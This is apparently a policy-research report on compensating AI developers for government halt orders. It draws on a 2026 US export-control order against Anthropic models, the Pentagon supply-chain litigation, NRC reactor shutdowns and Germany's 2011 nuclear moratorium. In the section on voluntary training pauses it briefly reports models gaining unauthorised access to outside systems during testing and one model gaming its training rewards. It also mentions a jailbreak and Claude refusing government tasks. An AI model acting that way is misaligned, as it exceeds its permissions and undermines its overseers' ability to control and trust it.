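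Anthropic would have had a stronger ultra vires claim than most, because of BIS's own advice about remote access. But such a claim becomes weaker the more reasonable the government's reading looks, and specialists disagreed about this reading. The government could also have shown the judge classified evidence and withheld it from the company, under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action*.

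Constitutional claims remain, because courts do not read a statute as excluding them unless Congress says so very clearly. Anthropic could have argued that it was denied due process because it had no hearing and received no details. It could also have argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. Winning on either ground would normally cancel the order but not compensate the company for the lost days. Compensation would require a separate claim, such as a claim that the government had taken its property.

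### The customer that sued

Anthropic negotiated, and one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, was the first to sue. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed its case in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the letter. The company is American, but its developers include Canadians working from Canada. Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that Commerce had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

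Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so there was no longer an order to suspend. Legion had called the harm "existential" and argued that a company cannot catch up after falling behind while AI is advancing so fast. Neither remedy would have compensated Legion for the 18 days. No payment to Anthropic or its customers appears in the public accounts of how the order ended.

The order caused different losses from those of a training halt. Anthropic lost the use of two products, but it could presumably still use its chips to run its other models or train new ones. Customers could switch to an older model or a competitor's, but they would have to rebuild whatever depended on Fable 5. For some users, no substitute would do. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the two models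 when it lost access to them.

### The supply-chain cases

Anthropic was already in court against the US government over a separate dispute. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic lost government and defence customers as a result, but could still sell to everyone else.

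The department made two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| In force during the case? | Until 26 March, when the judge suspended it | Yes; the court refused a stay on 8 April |
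| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, against Anthropic |
| Time from filing to ruling | 171 days | 200 days |

The California judge could apply the APA, which made a great difference. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record "slim". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The judge also compared the alleged danger with the government's behaviour just after the designation, when the department was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and telling it "we are very close here". The judge found the measures arbitrary, outside the statute and in breach of the First Amendment. The only claim to fail outright was an ultra vires claim, though it concerned the separation of powers rather than export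 law.

A judge could not have reviewed the June letter for arbitrariness, but could have considered similar evidence in a retaliation claim. Anthropic could have cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, as well as Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the order. The government could have pointed to the demonstrated jailbreak and to Commerce's decision to drop the controls within three weeks.

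In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided D.C. Circuit saw ample reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and the two sides had argued about whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing military operation. The California judge, by contrast, had treated one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as an ordinary product problem that Anthropic helped to fix.

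The courts also disagreed on when a company must be heard. The California court required a hearing before the government acted against Anthropic, because the government had shown no urgency. The Washington court required only prompt notice with reasons and a fair chance to respond afterwards. The Washington rule suits an urgent halt order better. But the June letter might have failed even that test if Anthropic is right that it received no specific reasons.

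For a halted developer, the most discouraging ruling is the D.C. Circuit's refusal to grant a stay in April. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during an active conflict. The court expedited the case but did not rule until September. A developer with 100,000 idle chips could expect the same answer if the government called its training run a security threat.

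Neither case was clearly over by November. Axios expected the government to appeal in California (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and in October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Negotiation over the June letter took 18 days, which helps explain why a company might prefer negotiating to litigating even with a good legal argument.

### Training pauses the companies chose

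Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic did interrupt training voluntarily, pausing parts of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Both had disclosed incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during testing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in this training for its latest models meant for release. OpenAI was also worried that its next model, Astra, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its own framework. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI gave no figure for the loss but wrote of "great cost and delays". Under its new rules, staff have 30 minutes to show that the most serious kind of alarm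 is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and covered only the higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, after Anthropic built a monitor for these environments, while some environments waited for a manual review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an earlier case in February, when the company discarded three days of training on a model that had begun to game its rewards and restarted from an older checkpoint.

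The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* notes that neither company stopped everything. If a developer can isolate the risky part of a run, an order to stop the whole run may be wider than necessary, and a tribunal could limit compensation to the loss caused by the excess. The conditions for resuming were also fairly concrete, such as a working monitor or a completed review. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, training resumes when the technical body deems it safe.

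Each company bore its own costs. A halting body could cite this against a later compensation claim, arguing that a careful developer would have paused anyway and so lost nothing through the order. Compensation could also discourage voluntary pauses, because a developer paid only for ordered halts would have a reason to report the problem and wait for the order.

### Replacing the letters with a statute

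Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and did not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Days before the letter arrived, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. This would change what the government has to prove, since a court could examine the outside assessment.

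Under the existing voluntary framework, set out in an executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. A developer that declines therefore risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic, subject to the same narrow review.

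The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, could narrow that review further. It would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. That would settle the main legal doubt about the June order in the government's favour, and a developer in Anthropic's position would lose its best ultra vires argument. Because the bill would amend the 2018 Act, the exemption from the APA would also cover the new power, and the developer would get no new way to contest the evidence unless Congress added a right of review.

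## Shutdown and stop-work orders by the US nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. It can order an operator to shut down a plant, or a builder to stop work, before any hearing. The Commerce Department had a similar power over Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the NRC must state its reasons in the order, and a panel independent of the NRC's staff can examine the evidence. The NRC has also used its power for decades, so there is a record of what happened to the companies afterwards.

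### How an immediately effective order works

The procedure is in section 2.202 of the NRC's rules. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of those rules, but it has left this procedure largely alone. In NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the agency expected its changes to have only a minimal effect on enforcement cases. Under the text in force in July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, an urgent case runs as follows:

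1. The NRC serves an order describing the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts behind it. For the order to take effect at once, the Commission must find that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was wilful, and must give reasons.
2. The operator normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and can demand a hearing. Other people whom the order may harm can request one too.
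3. With the answer or earlier, the operator can file a motion to set aside the immediate effect. It must argue, with supporting evidence, that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff have five days to respond.
4. A presiding officer, typically a licensing board of lawyers and technical experts, decides the motion "expeditiously". The board can hear witnesses but cannot allow subpoenas or discovery, and it cannot suspend the order in the meantime.
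5. If the board upholds the immediate effect, the operator can ask a federal court of appeals to review that decision. If the board sides with the operator, the case goes to the commissioners, and the order stays in force until they rule.

According to NRC (2015), the recipient of an ordinary NRC order can usually challenge it before it takes effect, so only urgent orders apply during the dispute. The same rule clarified that the operator must first produce evidence against an urgent order, but the staff must then persuade the board that the order was justified.

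To succeed, the staff need only adequate evidence, a standard close to the probable cause a police officer needs for an arrest. They must have reasonably trustworthy facts that would lead a cautious person to believe the charge and see a need for the order. An operator could win the motion by showing a plain error, such as a faulty reading. It would lose if the evidence was reasonable, even if the danger later turned out not to exist.

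When the NRC proposed the motion, it said a faster hearing properly balanced private and governmental interests. But the rule sets no date for the board's decision, and the board can postpone the full hearing for good cause. Companies that want to build reactors now get firmer schedules than companies whose reactors the NRC has shut. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes new rules for disputes over licence applications. These disputes once took years, but most should now end in about a year and the simplest in six months, and each hearing notice must include a target date. Even six months would cost the AI developer with 100,000 idle chips about $2.4 billion in lost use.

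An operator can consent to the order instead of disputing it, but it then gives up the hearing and any later challenge to the terms it accepted, including in court. A halted AI developer might be tempted to consent, much as Anthropic chose to negotiate, but doing so would make it much harder to claim compensation afterwards.

The courts of appeals can review NRC orders under the Administrative Procedure Act, which did not apply to the export-control letter. They can also suspend an order while they consider the case, though judges are reluctant to second-guess an agency on reactor safety.

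### Five reactors and one computer program

On 13 March 1979, the NRC ordered the operators of five reactors to shut them down or keep them shut: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee in Maine, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The operators had 48 hours to comply. Beaver Valley's owner had already shut it down on 9 March, and Surry 2 was idle for steam generator repairs.

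The problem was a program that the engineering firm Stone & Webster had used to calculate how earthquakes would strain safety-related pipes. According to the order signed by the NRC's head of reactor regulation (Denton, 1979), the program calculated the loads from horizontal and vertical shaking separately and then added them with their signs, so a negative load cancelled a positive one. If the loads were +6 and −5 units, the program would give a total of 1. Ignoring the signs would give 11, and the square root of the sum of the squares, another accepted method, would give about 7.8. A pipe could therefore pass the program's test but fail in an earthquake.

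The NRC learned the cause at a meeting on 8 March, spent three days checking calculations at Stone & Webster's offices, and issued the orders the next day. It was concerned that a single earthquake could break a reactor's cooling system and also disable the emergency cooling meant for such a break, though it had found no broken pipes. Denton told Congress that the annual chance of an earthquake stronger than the plants were designed for was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Weaker earthquakes were more likely, and might have been enough to damage pipes designed with the faulty program.

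The NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* gives the dates on which the orders ended. Kenneke (1979), an internal memorandum in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, estimates the daily cost of replacing the lost electricity, minus the cost of the nuclear fuel saved. Together they allow a rough calculation of the losses.

| Reactor | Order ended or operation permitted | Days from 13 March | Estimated cost per day | Approximate total |
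|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 24 May | 72 | $450,000 | $32 million |
| FitzPatrick | 14 August | 154 | $435,000 | $67 million |
| Surry 1 | 22 August | 162 | $340,000 | $55 million |
| Beaver Valley 1 | August | 141–171 | $160,000 | $23–27 million |

Surry 2 isn't in the table because its repairs would have kept it shut anyway. The estimates for the other four reactors add up to about $180 million in 1979 dollars. The estimate for FitzPatrick assumes that it would have run at full power, which is too generous because it ran at only 72% in January and 91% in February. On the other hand, oil prices rose sharply that year, and most of the replacement electricity came from oil.

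The plants also stayed shut much longer than officials had hoped. In April, Kenneke estimated that, at best, Maine Yankee would restart by the end of that month and the others by early June. The owners had to repeat more than 200 computer analyses, and engineers had to check each one. Some owners preferred further analysis to strengthening the pipe supports, apparently because they feared that new hardware would count as a plant modification and require a hearing before restart. A hearing meant to protect the parties could thus have prolonged the shutdown. Any AI treaty that requires a fresh approval whenever a developer changes its safeguards carries the same risk.

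The Maine Yankee order comes closest to a mistaken halt. The plant's owner reported in April that the corrected calculations showed no need for modifications. The NRC had at first thought that the faulty method affected much of the plant, but the final count was 19 pipe lines. Indian Point 2 in New York had the same error in 10 lines and never had to shut down for it. With another week of checking, the NRC might have let Maine Yankee keep running too. But the order was reasonable on the evidence the NRC had on 13 March.

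The NRC also did not weigh the owners' losses against the risk. FitzPatrick's owner asked it to lift the order at once, arguing in part that the area had little seismic activity and that Japanese reactors of the same type had performed well in earthquakes. The plant stayed shut until August. According to Kenneke, the NRC's lawyers thought it had no authority to consider broad economic effects such as higher oil imports. It could let a plant run while repairs were pending if this posed no undue risk. Once a plant was safe enough, the NRC could reject further measures that cost a great deal for little benefit, but cost could not justify running a plant below the minimum standard.

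The orders offered the owners no compensation, and households probably bore much of the cost. An Associated Press report in the Fort Myers News-Press, *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), predicted that customers would pay more for electricity. US utilities could often pass higher fuel costs on to customers through regulated prices. An AI developer has no such arrangement. If it raised prices after a halt, customers could move to a rival, so its investors would bear most of the loss.

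### The unfinished plant at Zimmer

In November 1982, the NRC suspended safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio, which its owners said was about 97% complete. Inspectors had found widespread failures in quality control, including poor records of welds and materials, so nobody could be sure the finished parts were sound. Before construction could resume, the main owner, Cincinnati Gas & Electric, had to obtain an independent review of its management and produce a plan for checking the existing work.

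The suspension was supposed to be temporary, but work on the nuclear plant never fully resumed. The project's estimated total cost roughly doubled in 1983, and in January 1984 the owners decided, without any further order from the NRC, to convert the plant to coal. It began producing electricity in 1991.

It would be hard to say how much of the loss the order caused. The defects predated it, and the owners would have had to correct them to get an operating licence. But the suspension added delay and interest when interest rates were high. If a tribunal had found the order unlawful, it could reasonably have awarded the cost of the extra delay and refused the cost of the repairs. It would be similarly hard to work out a halted AI developer's loss if inspectors found weak safeguards during the pause and the developer then abandoned the model because fixing them was too expensive.

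Ohio's utility regulators later kept a large part of the nuclear spending out of customers' bills, so shareholders paid for it. In 1979, customers had probably paid instead. The federal government paid nothing in either case. State regulators were much more willing to charge customers for an unavoidable interruption than for bad management. A compensation fund for AI halts could likewise reduce or refuse payment to a developer whose own failures led to the order.

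### The order the NRC did not issue at Davis-Besse

In 2001, the NRC asked the operators of vulnerable reactors to check for cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. It wanted the most susceptible plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. In November the NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December, but then deferred it and accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

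The inspection found that boric acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten a large hole through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. A burst lining would have caused a serious loss of cooling water. The plant did not restart until March 2004.

The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported in December 2002 that the wish to reduce FirstEnergy's financial losses had largely driven the decision. The inspector general also found that the agency had informally begun to demand something like absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the law required the operator to show reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and said the staff had decided on safety grounds. The discovery of the hole shows how much danger an inspection can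 miss while a plant is running, but it does not by itself prove that the staff judged the evidence badly, because they did not know about the hole when they made the compromise.

The delay was only 47 days. If the inspector general was right, the prospect of imposing a large loss on one company influenced officials who were not supposed to consider it. This somewhat supports compensating halted AI developers, because officials might act sooner if they knew the company would recover its costs. But the money would have to come from outside the halting body's budget, or its officials would have a new reason to hesitate.

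Davis-Besse also fits a wider pattern, in which long shutdowns happen far more often without an NRC order than with one. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC had shut five operating plants in 25 years, and that its choices seemed inconsistent because other plants with similar problems kept running. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* counts 38 US reactors that had to close for at least a year to restore safety margins in the 27 years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Many operators evidently stop under pressure or because their licence conditions require it, and a company that stops "voluntarily" has no order to challenge.

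### Licences and negligence claims

A reactor owner accepts the possibility of a shutdown when it takes a licence, because the Atomic Energy Act makes every licence subject to later safety rules and lets the NRC suspend or revoke it. The owner therefore never has an unconditional right to run the plant. The Act promises just compensation when the government takes over a plant whose licence it has revoked and operates it itself, but not when a plant merely stands idle.

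Most AI developers have no licence to train, so this argument would be weaker against them. A treaty could change that by requiring permits for large runs and making those permits subject to halt orders. Developers would then know the risk before they bought the chips, and would find it much harder to win a claim that a halt upset their legitimate expectations.

An owner could instead allege that officials were negligent. The US government is immune from such suits except where Congress has waived immunity, mainly in the Federal Tort Claims Act. NRC's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) removed most of the agency's own rules on these claims as duplicates, but the Act and the Justice Department's rules still bind it. The claimant must first file the claim with the agency and can sue only if the agency refuses to pay or takes more than six months to decide.

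The discretionary-function exception defeats most complaints about regulation. It protects policy judgements, even if officials abused their discretion. Courts ask whether a law or rule required a specific action. If it did not, they ask whether the choice was the kind that involves social, economic or political considerations. Deciding whether a reactor is too dangerous to run is close to a standard example of such a choice.

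The exception does not cover officials who ignore a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that federal officials had licensed it without first receiving required test data. The Supreme Court allowed the case to continue. A halted developer might use the same argument if officials skipped a compulsory step, such as confirming a sensor reading with a second instrument. It would still have to show that a private person would be liable for similar conduct under state law, and state courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

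### Three Mile Island and the failure to warn

The best-known negligence claim against the NRC concerned inaction. On 28 March 1979, 15 days after the five shutdown orders, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) put the cost of decontamination and repair at $500–600 million. The owner, General Public Utilities, also had to buy expensive replacement power and came close to a financial crisis.

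A very similar sequence had begun at Davis-Besse in September 1977, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, but at low power and without serious damage. General Public Utilities sought billions of dollars, arguing that the NRC knew about the incident, failed to understand it and negligently failed to warn other operators. A trial judge let the case go ahead in 1982, but in *General Public Utilities Corp. v. United States* (1984) a federal appeals court ruled that the discretionary-function exception barred it, because how the NRC investigated incidents and which warnings it sent out were matters of regulatory judgement.

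The owner's argument had some merit, since the NRC collected reports from every plant and could notice a pattern more easily than any single operator. But an agency that had to pay for every warning it failed to send might send so many that operators stopped reading them. Operators also remain responsible for the safety of their own plants.

A halting body that received confidential test results from many developers would be in a similar position. It might learn from one company's checkpoint that a training method was dangerous and fail to warn another company using the same method. US law would usually protect the officials' judgement whether they halted a run or failed to act. If a treaty made the body pay for mistaken halts but not for missed dangers, its officials would have a financial reason to let doubtful runs continue.

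### Takings and temporary bans

The government's Fifth Amendment duty to pay for property it takes doesn't depend on fault, so a takings claim is the most promising route to compensation for a mistaken halt. Large claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, where the owner normally has to accept that the order was valid and argue only about payment. An owner who thinks the order was unlawful has to challenge it in another court.

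Regulation can amount to a taking even if the owner keeps the property. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts consider the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Owners usually lose under this test, especially when they challenge safety rules. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government must generally pay compensation when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless the prohibited use was already unlawful, for example as a nuisance.

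*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned a 32-month ban on most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe, which a planning agency imposed while it prepared a plan to protect the water. Landowners argued that they had lost all use of their land during that time, so the *Lucas* rule entitled them to payment. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that an owner cannot treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property and claim that the government took all of it. The Court reasoned that the land would recover its value once the ban ended, and that automatic payment would make ordinary planning delays very expensive or encourage rushed decisions.

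The Court left open the possibility that a temporary ban could require compensation. Length is an important factor under *Penn Central*, and the majority suggested that a ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. The landowners had not pursued a *Penn Central* claim on appeal, so the Court did not decide whether one would have succeeded. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought that the restrictions had really lasted almost six years and looked much more like a taking than a normal delay.

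A takings claim over a 30-day AI halt would almost certainly fail under *Tahoe-Sierra*, as would a claim over a halt as long as Maine Yankee's 72 days. A two-year halt would be less clear-cut. The developer could argue that a half-trained model, unlike land, never recovers the value it loses during a ban. The government would reply that the chips can be used for other work, and could quote *Lucas*, where the Court wrote that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should expect that new rules might make it worthless.

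Owners occasionally win compensation. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), a federal appeals court upheld compensation for turkey breeders whose flock had lost most of its value under a bird flu quarantine, although the breeders had done nothing wrong and their birds had never caught the disease. A developer halted because of a danger in someone else's model could make a similar argument. But in *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009), the same court refused to compensate an egg producer for restrictions meant to stop salmonella, finding that the economic harm was not severe enough to outweigh the public health purpose.

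## Germany's reactor shutdowns after Fukushima

In 2011, Germany shut down nuclear reactors first by administrative order and then by statute. In March, days after a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the authorities ordered the country's seven oldest reactors offline for three months. That summer, parliament passed a statute that required every reactor to close by a fixed date, the last by the end of 2022. Courts found the March orders unlawful and the statute mostly lawful, but the owners received compensation only for the statute.

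### The three-month shutdown

The federal government directs nuclear supervision in Germany, but state ministries issue the orders. *EnBW* (Lang and Lang 2016) describes a letter of 16 March in which the federal environment ministry asked the states to shut the seven reactors for at least three months, arguing that the plants' age and the accident in Japan created a suspicion of danger. The ministry in Baden-Württemberg sent its order the same day, in largely the same words, and said it was acting at the federal ministry's request. This resembles the usual design for AI halts, where the federal ministry corresponds to the halting body and the states to the host state.

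Hesse followed on 18 March with orders against the utility RWE's two reactors at Biblis. RWE lost less operating time than the length of the orders suggests. According to the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), a parliamentary inquiry report, Biblis B was already offline for maintenance that RWE had planned to finish on 22 May. The order expired on 18 June, so that reactor can have lost only about four weeks of operation. Biblis A was due to start a long maintenance stoppage on 17 June.

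### Why the Biblis orders were unlawful

RWE sued on 1 April in Hesse's highest administrative court. The orders expired before the judges could rule, so RWE asked them instead to declare that the orders had been unlawful. In July 2012 the court agreed to continue the case, because RWE seriously intended to claim damages and such a claim was not obviously hopeless. Without a similar rule, courts might never review a 30-day AI halt, because the halt would nearly always end before they could rule.

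On 27 February 2013, the court ruled for RWE on two grounds, each sufficient by itself. It found that the orders were procedurally unlawful because the ministry had not properly heard RWE before issuing them. It also found them unlawful in substance because the legal conditions for a shutdown had not been met, the ministry had not used its discretion properly, and the measure was disproportionate.

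Hesse's failure to hear RWE before ordering the shutdown is hard to justify on grounds of urgency. The federal government announced the shutdown on 14 March, which left Hesse four days to ask RWE for comments. The ministry's specialists had raised legal doubts, and of the four states involved, only Hesse stated in its order that it was dispensing with a hearing. Hesse also never corrected the omission by hearing RWE while the case was pending.

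Hesse tried to appeal, but on 20 December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court refused to take the case. The lack of a hearing was enough to support the judgment, so the federal judges did not consider whether the ministry had adequate grounds for a shutdown. The Hessian court's findings on that point still stood, and they would have helped RWE if the state had argued that a proper hearing would have led to the same order. The first ruling on the three-month order took almost 23 months, and the dispute over its legality took nearly 33 to end.

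### Three suits for damages

RWE then claimed about €235 million from Hesse and the federal government. Two other utilities, E.ON and EnBW, had not challenged their orders in 2011 but sued for damages after RWE won its challenge. Gleiss Lutz, the law firm that advised E.ON, reports that the company had first sought an out-of-court settlement. EnBW argued that it had to sue to protect its shareholders, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*.

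| | RWE | E.ON | EnBW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Biblis A and B | Unterweser and Isar 1 | Neckarwestheim I and Philippsburg I |
| Challenged the order in 2011? | Yes, within two weeks | No | No |
| Damages suit | August 2014 | October 2014 | December 2014 |
| Sum claimed | About €235 million | €382 million | €261 million |
| Outcome | Claim given up, no award | Dismissed in July 2016; E.ON appealed, then gave up the claim | Dismissed in April 2016 |

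EnBW's claim covered the period from mid-March to 6 August 2011, when the statute took effect. The claim comes to about €1.8 million a day for two large reactors, far less than the $13 million a day for 100,000 idle AI chips.

Lang and Lang explain why the regional court in Bonn rejected EnBW's claim. EnBW could not recover from the federal government because the federal government had not issued the order. It could not recover from Baden-Württemberg because it had never challenged the order, although the court thought a challenge would probably have succeeded. It also could not recover for the time after 16 June, more than a third of the period in the claim, because the order had expired by then.

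The Bonn court considered the shutdown order unlawful partly because Hesse's ministry had simply adopted a decision that others had made. Yet the federal ministry, which had made the decision, was not liable for it. Under an AI treaty, a host state that copied a halting body's decision could likewise have to pay for a choice it had not really made. Hesse had received a political assurance that the federal government would accept liability in disputes with the utilities. A treaty could put such a promise in writing by requiring the halting body to reimburse a host state that loses in its own courts.

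### Should E.ON and EnBW have sued at once?

Under German law, a company generally must try to have an unlawful order set aside before it can claim compensation from the state. The Bonn court reasoned that a suit would have protected EnBW completely, because filing one would have suspended the order and allowed both reactors to keep running. The court treated any fears EnBW had about its customers and image as business considerations that did not excuse its failure to sue. The regional court in Hanover dismissed E.ON's claim for the same reason.

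E.ON had replied that a lawsuit would have outlasted the three-month moratorium, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *E.ON fail to win compensation for German plant closures*. The Biblis case shows that this was true, but E.ON's reply does not answer the court's point, because filing the suit would have suspended the shutdown order long before any judgment.

E.ON also argued, as DW reported, that its plants would still have been offline long enough to cause similar losses. This argument is better, because RWE did sue, two weeks into the moratorium, and its reactors stayed offline anyway. German authorities can override the suspension by ordering immediate enforcement, and Hesse consulted the federal ministry about this after RWE sued. An operator that restarted one of the country's oldest reactors that spring would probably have received such an order within days. It would then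 have needed a judge to lift the order in urgent proceedings, only weeks after Fukushima.

The courts therefore probably overestimated how much E.ON and EnBW could have saved, but they had good reason to expect the companies to try. When a company challenges an order promptly, the authority learns that it may have to pay compensation and can still change its mind. EnBW, by contrast, questioned the legality of the moratorium in April 2011 but said in the same statement that it would not go to court, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*. State and municipal bodies in Baden-Württemberg controlled the company, so the state had an interest on both sides, which may have made a suit unattractive.

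The German rule would suit AI halts badly if appeals did not suspend the halt, because suing would often not have reduced the loss. A treaty could instead require a written objection within, say, two weeks, and reduce compensation only by the amount that an earlier objection would have saved. The deadline should probably also pause during negotiations. Anthropic got the June 2026 export controls lifted in 18 days without suing, and a strict duty to go to court first would have given it a reason to litigate instead.

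### The claims disappear into a deal on nuclear waste

None of the three suits led to a payment. On 9 December 2016, the operators told parliamentary groups that they would withdraw their suits over the moratorium, according to *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an* (Vogt and Heil, 2016), a statement by two Social Democratic members of parliament. Clean Energy Wire's *Utilities relinquish compensation claims* cites an estimate of €600–800 million for the claims they gave up.

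In return, the state limited the operators' liability for nuclear waste. They would pay about €23 billion into a public fund, and the state would take over storage and the risk of higher costs. Under the June 2017 contract, Bundesrepublik Deutschland's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag*, the operators also had to pay the costs of the suits they withdrew, including the state's recoverable legal costs.

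RWE had won on legality and E.ON had lost its claim for damages, yet both gave up their claims in the same deal. The waste settlement in that deal was so much larger that nobody can say what RWE's victory was worth. Large AI developers also have other business with governments, such as defence contracts and access to power, so they could easily trade a claim over a halt for concessions elsewhere. A small developer without such business would depend much more on the courts.

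### The phase-out statute and the Constitutional Court

Germany had decided to phase out nuclear power well before Fukushima. A 2002 law gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce, and owners could transfer unused amounts to newer plants. It set no final date. In late 2010, a new government added enough production rights to keep the plants running for an average of 12 more years. The summer 2011 statute cancelled this addition and gave every reactor a closing date.

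RWE, E.ON and the Swedish state-owned utility Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the statute violated their right to property. The court ruled on 6 December 2016, more than five years after the statute took effect. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), it found the phase-out largely constitutional. The German constitution requires compensation for expropriation, but the court held that the phase-out was not an expropriation because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the owners' property. The statute only limited how the owners could use it. Such a limit requires compensation only where the burden would otherwise be disproportionate or unequal.

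Under that test, the companies could not claim for the 12 extra years. Parliament had granted those years for political reasons, the companies had done nothing to earn them, and a few months was too little time for the companies to have adapted their business to the extension.

The production rights of 2002 were different because lawmakers had granted them as compensation for ending the plants' previously unlimited right to operate. RWE and Vattenfall could not use up their remaining rights in their own plants before the new closing dates, but their competitors could. Parliament could have avoided this by staggering the dates differently, without delaying the final exit, so it had to provide a remedy.

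The court also required a remedy for money that owners, relying on the 2010 extension, had spent on their plants up to the moratorium letter of 16 March 2011. The government had encouraged them to invest, and they had no reason to expect a reversal within the same parliamentary term.

An AI developer with an ordinary training permit would be closer to the position of the reactor owners with the 12 extra years. Its claim would be much stronger if the state had promised it a certain amount of computation in exchange for giving up something, such as an existing right to train larger models.

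Vattenfall's right to complain was in doubt because the Swedish state owns it, and companies owned by the German state generally cannot rely on fundamental rights against Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) made an exception for companies owned by another EU member state, citing the constitution's openness to European law. The judges noted that a foreign state's company has no influence within the German government and would otherwise have no remedy against a statute. EnBW could not have used this exception because its public owners were German.

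### A compensation law that never took effect

The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the statute. Parliament passed a compensation law that summer, which would take effect only if the European Commission approved it under state aid rules or gave binding notice that it needed no approval. The Commission's competition department sent only an informal opinion, but the German government announced that the law was in force.

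Vattenfall's companies complained again and won. The Federal Constitutional Court held in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the law had never taken effect, because this required a binding notice and the letter in question was expressly non-binding. The court added that the law would have been inadequate anyway. To qualify for compensation, companies had to try to sell their unused production rights to competitors on adequate terms, but the law did not specify in advance which terms they had to accept, so a company that received a poor offer had to accept it or risk getting nothing.

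The court did not object to denying compensation to an owner who turns down a reasonable sale. A treaty under which halted developers are expected to rent out their idle chips should define a reasonable offer in advance, perhaps as a percentage of a published rental index. Otherwise, a developer would have to guess at a price in the first week of the halt, and a tribunal might decide years later that the guess was wrong.

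### Vattenfall's second route

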